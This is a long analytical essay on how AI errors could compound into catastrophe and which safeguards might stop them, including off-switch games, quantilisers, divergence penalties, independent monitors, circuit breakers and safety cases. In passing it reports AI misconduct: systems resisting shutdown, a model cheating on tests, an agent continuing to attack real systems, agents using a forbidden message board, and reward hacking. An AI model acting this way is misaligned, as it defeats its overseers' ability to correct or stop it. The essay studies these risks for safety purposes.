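Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with a simple rule, not AI. Basic arithmetic was enough to show that the rule was wrong, and critics showed this within months. An AGI that assessed each person's circumstances separately might have no single rule for critics to test. A department using AGI might also be unable to explain the debts it claimed, whereas the department running Robodebt could have explained them but chose not to.

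A good AGI could also have avoided the error by reading millions of payslips, telephoning employers and pointing out that the law required using fortnightly income. But better advice would have made little difference to officials who wanted to ignore it. The government's own lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, and officials went ahead without the necessary change in the law.

Other features would carry over. A government could still use AGI to send demands faster than people could answer them, put the burden of proof on the recipients, and judge the results by the money saved. Overseers would still depend on the department for information, and might also depend on the AGI if it wrote the department's answers to their questions.

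Australia may already be repeating one of these mistakes by preventing the people best placed to notice an error from correcting it. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes a warning in November 2026 from an Australian research group, the Centre for Public Integrity. The group says that a tool for deciding how much home care elderly people receive often underestimates their needs, and that human assessors are not allowed to correct its results.

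### An algorithm that lasted four days

England dealt with a faulty algorithm much faster in August 2020. The government had cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical model. The model gave great weight to each school's past results, which could lower the grades of a brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record. On 13 August pupils learned that about 39 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had recommended. They protested, and four days later ministers abandoned the model and used the teachers' grades.

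This model was not AI either, and the government at first defended it just as firmly. But hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning, and they and their teachers could see that something was wrong. Their families included many people whom ministers could not safely ignore. By contrast, Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who each had to work out alone whether the government had made a mistake.

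England also had the teachers' grades ready as an alternative. These were flawed too, because they were much more generous than the previous year's results, but ministers could adopt them overnight. Even so, universities gave some places to other applicants in the four days before the change.

Most decisions by an AGI would probably resemble Robodebt more than the exam results. A patient sent home too early usually doesn't know what a doctor would have decided, and a thousand such patients may never find out about one another.

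### Getting what we measure

Robodebt and the grading model each had a specific fault that somebody could correct. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a society could lose control of its future without any single identifiable fault.

Christiano argues that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly. A system can try many ways of persuading people to vote for a candidate, measure which work, and improve. It cannot easily do the same for helping voters understand the issues, because nobody has a quick measure of understanding. People currently pursue such goals by reasoning about them. As AI gets more powerful, he expects the goals that machines can measure to win out over those that people can only reason about.

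At first this would look like progress. Police forces would use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, partly by preventing crime. Later it would become easier to hide failures and discourage people from complaining. Companies would start by making better products and end up manipulating their customers and regulators.

People would notice some of these errors and improve the measures, as they do now. But Christiano thinks the arrangement would eventually become too complicated for them to correct without AI. They would then have to judge the AI's corrections by another measure, which could fail in the same way. Many systems pursuing their own targets would also work against any large reform. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong.

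The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis. This failure is a form of misalignment, whereas the slow decline requires only that systems do well on their targets.

Christiano offers no formal model or estimate of how likely this is. His account also gives little weight to people who act on things nobody measures. Robodebt, for example, ended because courts and lawyers asked whether it was legal, which could not be judged from the amount it saved.

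### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's argument is about what AI systems aim for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens to governments, companies and cultures that no longer need people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
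2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting, and also indirectly, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to influence the laws that govern it.
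6. If enough systems drift in this way, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income as pay, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies mostly sell to people who earn money by working. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has helped persuade governments to provide schools and extend political rights. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it would normally die out with them, but it could survive if AI systems spread it.

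Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy, though they may be richer than today. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of what their civilisation produces.

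The early signs could be reassuring. In a simplified simulation in the paper, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would have little time to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with machines working alone. Competition will favour those teams if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

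*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government. When officials see human deliberation as slow and expensive, they delegate more to AI, people lose the ability to do the work, and nobody can challenge the results.

These are theoretical arguments about a technology that does not yet exist. Kulveit and colleagues infer from history that states look after people because they need them. Many oil-rich states fit this pattern, since they can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens' work and are autocracies. Norway is an exception, because it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If institutions can outlast the economic need that helped to create them, the third step becomes less certain.

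### The reply from sociology

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this leave out too much of how people behave. He objects that the feedback in them only makes matters worse, when in reality a trend that threatens people also gives them a reason to organise against it. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

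He also objects to treating technology as a force that develops by its own logic. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Governments and companies have interests in AI, and what they choose to fund and permit shapes which kinds exist.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would resist, but they think the same changes would put pressure on the systems people might use to do so, such as the state and the media. They also think competition puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage.

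Both sides could be right at different times. Workers who fear for their jobs can strike while their employer still needs them, and voters can elect a government that taxes or restricts AI. Once machines do most of the work, a strike achieves little. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but he doesn't show that they would succeed, and he thinks social conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

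### Harms that make one another worse

A society might be able to correct any one of these problems but not several at once. Bales (2025) explores this possibility in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He considers each of three claims plausible enough to investigate, but not proven: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they could destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

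His harms include accidents, cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and growing inequality. He argues that they interact mainly because some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest:

- Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest, which leaves the state less able to act.
- Responding to one emergency uses up people and money that another one needs. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
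- Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, so those with the most power may have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

The formula for accumulated harm helps explain why unrest and disinformation together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a fault harms 100 people a day and the authorities take ten days to correct it, so it harms 1,000 people. If unrest doubles the daily harm, the total is 2,000. If disinformation triples the delay, the total is 3,000. If both happen, the effects multiply and the total is 6,000, compared with 4,000 if the separate increases were simply added.

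Bales assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. Even then, he thinks a polycrisis could lead to extreme concentrations of power, or to a world run by AI systems that compete on behalf of rival groups. A polycrisis could also make an AI takeover easier, because a society in disorder would be less able to recognise or resist one.

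He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, and he notes that one harm can sometimes reduce others. For example, a dramatic accident might frighten governments into regulating AI carefully, which would prevent other harms. His model therefore describes a possible catastrophe without estimating how likely it is.

### What makes a loss permanent

Even a very large harm can be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may still have the right to decide, other systems to turn to and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger is that these safeguards could disappear too, perhaps without anyone noticing.

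Suppose a country has 10,000 people who can run its electricity grid by hand and needs 2,000 of them to restart it if its AI system fails. If a tenth of those remaining retire each year and nobody replaces them, the number falls below 2,000 in the sixteenth year. The AI keeps the power on that year as usual, so the country doesn't discover the shortage until the AI fails.

Even then, engineers could come from abroad, or people could learn the work again from manuals. The loss would be permanent only if other countries were in the same position and people could not relearn the skill before the lack of power destroyed what they needed to do so. That is far more likely if every country has adopted similar systems and let the same skills decline. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which many smaller disruptions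 accumulate and weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

Society may depend on the same system to prevent a disaster and to recover from it. If a health ministry relied on one AI system to detect epidemics, allocate treatment and rebuild services afterwards, a single failure could leave it unable to do any of these.

Political losses can also become permanent when those who benefit from a bad arrangement can stop anyone from changing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even history's cruellest governments needed people to work and fight for them, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A state that didn't need people to work or fight for it would not have this limit.

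### Why societies usually recover

Humanity has recovered from disasters such as the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. People have also corrected slow, nearly invisible errors before they became catastrophic. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering.

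Robodebt also supports this argument, because nobody had to design a special institution to correct it. The program was wrong for years and its overseers failed to correct it, but journalists, charities and lawyers kept pressing until the government ended it and repaid the money.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which may make even a sound bank fail. A society that expects AI to cause serious harm might likewise restrict it before the harm begins. This could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also be misguided.

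This record is a good reason to doubt that one AI error, however large, would end a civilisation. It is weaker evidence about a society that has handed most of its important decisions to AGI. Scientists discovered the ozone hole with instruments that the makers of ozone-depleting gases did not control, and industry could develop substitutes. The people who fought Robodebt could go to courts that the program did not run. If AGI also supplied the measurements, advised the judges and ran the only working alternative, critics of a faulty decision would have to rely on the system they were trying to correct.

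## What could prevent an error from becoming a catastrophe

Safeguards can help prevent a catastrophe at any of four stages. A better objective makes the first error less likely, speed limits slow its spread, independent checks help people stop it, and staff who can still work by hand help a society recover. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all four fail together only once in 10,000 errors. But if they all depend on the same AI system, they could fail together once in ten.

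### Correcting the objective as the system works

Designers who cannot write a complete objective can still revise an incomplete one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such revisions to their model of a system that depletes whatever its objective omits. At regular intervals, a person observes the state of the world and then gives the system a new proxy objective, keeps the old one, or switches the system off.

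Revising the objective does not guarantee safety by itself, because between two reviews a wasteful system could destroy a huge amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only completely safe choice would be to switch such a system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces the omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the others.

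The designer's job is then to name the attributes that matter most at that moment. The paper measures this by an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the gain in true utility from a little more of it, divided by the resources that this uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂R/∂sᵢ)

In the paper's recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start at 1, where the sensitivity is 0.5, and diversity and well-being start at 7, where it is about 0.07, so the designers are right to reward revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and true utility is at its maximum of 20, so the designers should stop.

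Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the world stays close to its state when the designer chose the proxy. The system must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to react. If revenue and engagement each rise by one point a day, the recommender is at its best when people review it after four days, but waiting a week is too late because diversity and well-being have already fallen to zero.

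In another version of the model, the system is not allowed to affect anything outside its current proxy. If the designers also revise the proxy regularly, this leads to the best possible state. But they would have to stop the system from affecting things they never thought to list.

The proofs also assume that designers can see the true state of the world and know how much each attribute matters, including those they left out of the objective. A health authority can see a full waiting room, but it may not learn for months that patients are dying at home. The Robodebt scheme lasted years partly because the harm didn't appear in the figures that ministers watched.

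### A system that is unsure what people want

Revision works only if the system accepts it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives one reason a system might do so. In its model, a robot has a plan but doesn't know how much a person would value the result. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the person will stop the plan if it is harmful and allow it otherwise.

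Suppose the bed system believes a plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once brings 2 units on average, and switching itself off brings none. Waiting for a perfect judge brings 6. If the judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, waiting still brings 4. When the possible good and harm are equal, as here, waiting beats acting as long as

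the person's error rate < the chance, in the system's view, that the plan is harmful

The formula also shows that the incentive to wait can disappear as a system learns more about people and becomes surer of its plans. Once it is 99 per cent sure that a plan is good, it gains by waiting only if the person errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky has made this objection and calls the problem "fully updated deference".

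Ignoring a person's shutdown command does no harm if the system has learned correctly, but it is dangerous if the system is certain and wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which a mistake in the system's starting assumptions leads it to ignore such a command. Designers could try to keep the system permanently uncertain, but they would have to decide how uncertain it should be, and a system with too much uncertainty would constantly ask for help.

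A related idea is to treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes that a designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind, so it is weak evidence of what the designer wants in other situations. In one example, the designer of a robot thinks about grass and dirt paths but forgets about lava. The robot walks across the lava if it takes the objective literally, but goes round it if it considers what else the designer might have meant.

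A bed system built this way might have become more cautious when the new infection arrived, since nobody had written its objective with that infection in mind. But if it were cautious about everything new, it might also refuse to use a new treatment that would save most of the patients.

### Written principles

A principle can apply to an action regardless of its result. "Do not deceive the people who check your work" would forbid counting trolleys as beds and rewriting a simulator to pass its tests, as well as tricks that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI publishes a long document of such principles, the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version of the constitution combines a few absolute prohibitions with explanations meant to guide the model's judgement.

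Broad principles can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 leading models scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 of these scenarios, and the disagreement often pointed to a contradiction or ambiguity in the developers' specifications. An AGI that applied an ambiguous principle to millions of people would in effect decide what that principle meant.

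Models also break clear principles. A reminder sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's cheating in the CheatBench tests, to 3 per cent, but did not end it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company's systems after recognising that they were real. These results suggest that principles make bad behaviour much rarer but do not rule it out. A failure rate of 3 per cent might be tolerable when a programmer reads the code afterwards, but it would be far too high for decisions that nobody can reverse.

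### Penalties for straying from a safe baseline

Designers who expect their objective to have gaps can limit how hard the system optimises it. Marklund and colleagues study a system that chooses a set of probabilities P over its possible policies so as to maximise

λ × (average proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the baseline, an even mixture of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system departs from the baseline, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Each policy's probability is then proportional to its baseline probability multiplied by e^(λ × its proxy reward). At λ = 0, the system follows the baseline.

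Their Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a designer who can give the system only a little information about what people want. However small the amount, some combination of proxy and λ produces a better average result than the baseline, provided only that some baseline policies sometimes turn out better than others. A little pressure moves the system towards the better policies before it reaches the extreme ones that exploit the proxy's gaps.

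The theorem shows that a suitable setting exists, but not how to find it. It also doesn't show that a designer's existing proxy would work. The improvement could be tiny, and it is over a very low baseline, such as a robot that falls over and lies still.

An example with made-up numbers shows why finding the setting matters. Suppose the baseline contains a million equally likely policies. One is disastrous but earns a proxy reward of 1, and the rest are harmless and earn 0.5 each.

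| Optimisation pressure, λ | Chance of the disastrous policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 20 | 1 in 46 |
| 30 | about 3 in 4 |

Designers who tested the system at 10 would probably see nothing wrong, and might conclude that they could safely triple the pressure.

Developers of language models use a similar penalty, which keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself during training. Even when the penalty works, it can prevent useful changes. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training experiments in which these penalties forced a choice between stability and improvement. At a very high setting, the penalty discouraged good and bad changes about equally.

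The penalty can also fail to prevent harm, for example when the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a system can then earn an extremely high proxy reward while staying very close to its baseline and achieving nothing of value. It can do this by producing wildly overrated outputs only slightly more often than before.

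Suppose 1 output in 100 million gets an undeserved score of about 10,000. If the system produces such an output once in 1,000 attempts, its average score rises by about 10, but the penalty is only about 0.01. If an even rarer output scores a million, producing it once in 100,000 attempts raises the average by the same amount, and the penalty is even smaller.

Loosening the penalty can keep improving the real result when extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available models that score text, and the scores appeared mostly to fit this favourable case. They caution that errors in practice are probably related to quality, and that future scoring systems may make larger errors. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure.

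A penalty's effectiveness also depends on its baseline, which is usually a prediction of what trusted people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how relying on a prediction can weaken the penalty in unfamiliar situations. Suppose no doctor would ever respond to a new infection by emptying every intensive-care ward. A predictor that has never seen such an infection cannot rule out that response, and might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that empties the wards then incurs a penalty of log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, whereas the penalty would be infinite if the baseline were the doctors' actual behaviour.

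More training data helps surprisingly little, because simple but unprecedented events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under such a penalty and found some evidence of the problem, though the result was bad rather than catastrophic. They suggest a baseline that asks people for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can yet run such a system at a useful size.

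### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to hold back optimisation. A *quantiliser*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), works as follows:

1. Start from a trusted baseline, such as the plans that competent hospital managers might choose, with the probability of each.
2. Rank the plans by the proxy objective.
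3. Keep only the best fraction q.
4. Choose one of those at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

Throwing away the rest makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before. If the baseline has a chance p of choosing a disastrous plan, then

chance of disaster ≤ p / q

With q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the chance of choosing a disastrous plan is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the proxy ranks every disastrous plan at the top. Taylor proved that a quantiliser is the best strategy among those that keep the expected harm this low.

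A quantiliser also avoids a weakness of systems that aim only for a "good enough" result. Such a system might build a second machine that optimises without limit, as an effective way to reach its target. Hospital managers almost never build such machines, so a quantiliser based on them would rarely do so either.

The same arithmetic limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If ordinary researchers have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan that cures a disease, the quantiliser's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. This is a severe restriction on an AGI whose main attraction is doing what people cannot.

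The guarantee rules nothing out if the baseline chooses a disastrous plan 1 time in 100, because the limit on the chance of disaster at q = 0.01 is then 100 per cent. Even when the limit is small, the risk can add up over many decisions. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for each independent decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions could be 63 per cent.

The risk is even greater with sequences of decisions. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, and a manager has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each, so the manager causes the disaster one time in a million. If each of these steps makes up the top 1 per cent of options ranked by the proxy, a quantiliser that chooses step by step will take all three every time. Choosing the whole plan in one draw would restore the limit of 1 in 10,000, but would also limit the chance of finding an excellent long plan.

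Finally, somebody has to supply the trusted baseline distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from, and nobody has a good general answer. Testers would struggle to show that only one in a million of the managers' plans causes a disaster. And an action that is safe when one manager takes it may be dangerous if the same system takes it in every hospital on the same day.

### Matching authority to what people can undo

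A health authority could let the bed system move patients between wards by itself, because staff can move them back. It could require a doctor's approval for each discharge and a board vote to close a hospital. A bad plan that needs approval has no effect until somebody approves it, so this safeguard acts on the first link of the chain.

It also saves people's attention for decisions that need it. If a reviewer gets 400 allocations a shift and only four are hard to reverse, she could ignore the others and spend two hours on each of those four.

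The approvals cause delay, and a patient waiting for a doctor's signature occupies a bed that someone else needs. Somebody also has to identify correctly, beforehand, which decisions need approval. If the authority leaves this to the bed system, one wrong label can remove the check.

Decisions that are easy to reverse one at a time may be hard to reverse together. Nurses can undo a single transfer, but if the system makes 5,000 in one night and fills every intensive-care bed in the region, the nurses cannot undo them all before the next ambulances arrive. The authority would need limits on the total number of decisions as well as rules for each one.

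Bengio and colleagues suggest other restrictions, such as limiting a system's knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short time ahead. Each restriction makes an AGI less general.

### Independent checks

Bengio and colleagues also propose a separate AI system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is above a limit people have chosen. Training would reward this system for explaining what it observes and estimating probabilities, not for changing the world. The researchers hope this would keep it from having goals of its own. Their paper is a research plan, and much of it is untested.

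The limit has to account for how many decisions the main system makes. If a country's systems make ten million decisions a day, allowing any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm could let through as many as ten harmful actions every day.

The check also has to fail in different cases from the system it checks. Suppose the bed system makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions and the checker misses 1 error in 100. If the failures are independent, an error gets through once in a million decisions. If the checker has the same blind spot as the bed system for 30 per cent of those errors, one gets through about once in 33,000 decisions. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, buying the checker from another supplier may not be enough. A fixed rule, such as refusing any plan that leaves no intensive-care bed free, is much cruder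 than a second AI but more likely to fail in different cases from the bed system.

Aircraft designers have long guarded against shared errors by using computers of different designs. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer from different manufacturers, running different software, so one programming error is less likely to disable them all. Two designs cost more than one, and programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes.

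A check can add a new way to fail. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an approaching plane and instructs them to climb or descend, independently of air-traffic control. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the system instructed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while a controller was telling them to descend. They followed the controller and hit a cargo plane whose crew had followed their system's instruction to descend. All 71 people on both planes died. International rules now state more clearly that pilots should follow the system over the controller. A hospital using two AI systems would likewise need a rule, set in advance, for which one staff should follow when the two disagree.

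A safeguard on Boeing's 737 MAX caused two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time, and false readings set it off repeatedly on both flights.

### Speed limits and circuit breakers

Limiting how much a system can do per day gives people more time to stop an error. Suppose a faulty system for managing hospital beds would wrongly discharge 500 patients a day, and staff take four days to notice. It would wrongly send home 2,000 patients without a limit, but only 200 if it could discharge no more than 50 patients a day above the usual number. In a real emergency, however, a hospital may have to empty its beds faster than the limit allows, so somebody must be able to lift the limit, and they may do so too readily.

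A *circuit breaker* stops all activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. A five-second pause in futures trading helped end the flash crash of 2010. American regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares and revised the rules for the whole market, so that a 7 per cent fall in the main share index now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time the market reopened without a collapse like the one in 2010. Prices still fell on some of those days, because investors had good reasons to sell. Nobody knows for certain what would have happened without the pauses.

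China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had a reason to sell before the market shut. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the regulators suspended it.

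Electricity grids also provide evidence that automatic safeguards can either contain a failure or spread it. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost a large amount of generation within moments of a lightning strike. Automatic equipment saved the rest of the grid by cutting off about a million customers to balance supply and demand, and engineers restored the power in less than an hour. But protective software shut down some trains during the disturbance, and a number of them could not restart until a technician arrived, causing many hours of delays. In the North American blackout of August 2003, protective relays responded to overloaded lines as if they had short circuits and disconnected them. This pushed more power onto other lines and helped the blackout spread to about 50 million people.

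Requiring such limits doesn't ensure that they work. American regulators had already ordered brokers to have controls against runaway trading when Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012. They later fined the firm $12 million because its controls were inadequate.

Circuit breakers work best when danger shows up at once in a number people already measure, such as a share price or the frequency of a power supply. A false welfare debt or a patient sent home too early sets off no alarm. An authority could create a breaker for such harms, for example by stopping automatic discharges if readmissions rise by a fifth, but it would have to know beforehand which harm to look for.

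### Working without the system

Manual fallback supports the last link, a society's ability to recover. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled substations. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

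People who rarely practise a task may not be able to take it over from an automated system. On an Air France flight over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. The investigators noted that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

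Practising without AI systems costs money and somewhat reduces performance. If a health authority ran one hospital without its AI system for a day each month, patients there would probably wait longer on that day. But staff would keep their skills, and the authority would find out whether its paper forms, telephone lists and spare equipment worked.

Keeping people trained to run essential systems by hand may cost little compared with what it protects. A country that needs 2,000 people to restart its grid by hand, and loses a tenth of them each year, can maintain that number by training 200 replacements a year. It is difficult to persuade a government to keep paying for these workers through 20 years in which they aren't needed.

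Fallback plans also have to work when systems fail everywhere at once. Staff who can run one hospital by hand may be unable to run every hospital that way, and neighbouring regions cannot help if their systems have the same fault. An authority would need to decide in advance which services to keep going.

### Safety cases, audits and incident reports

A company that profits from a system may not adopt these safeguards voluntarily. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator has to accept it before the installation can run. Under Robodebt, by contrast, citizens had to prove that the system was wrong.

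A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

It would be hard to collect evidence that an AGI with authority over irreversible decisions is safe, because showing that an error is very rare takes an enormous trial. A convincing safety case would probably have to rely less on the system's record than on limits to its authority and people's proven ability to work without it.

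In late 2026 the rules for the most capable AI models are a mixture of binding and voluntary ones:

- **European Union, binding:** The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.
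- **European Union, voluntary:** A code of practice from July 2025 offers developers a way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to give the Commission a written justification that a model's risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case, and in many cases to use outside evaluators.
- **California, binding:** A law known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators.
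- **Elsewhere, mostly voluntary:** Developers decide for themselves whether to write a full safety case, and they usually decide how much an outside investigator may see.

These rules mainly concern the companies that develop models. A health authority that gives a model control of every hospital bed creates a different risk. The developer's safety case cannot fully cover it, because the risk depends on the authority's staff, links to other systems and ability to switch the model off.

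Outside audits help only if the auditor can get evidence independently. The Ombudsman's report on Robodebt relied heavily on the department and ended up protecting the scheme. METR's investigators had limited time and access at OpenAI, but their account of the agents' motives still differed from the company's, which suggests that even a limited inspection can add information. As in financial auditing, an auditor who is paid by the company and hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient.

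Incident reporting can stop the same fault from doing harm in many places. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. The reports give other crews a chance to learn of a danger before it kills anyone. Flying has become much safer since then, although better aircraft and training also contributed.

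California's law covers less. Most of its reporting categories involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report a near miss. But near misses can reveal a great deal. For example, OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a forbidden message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
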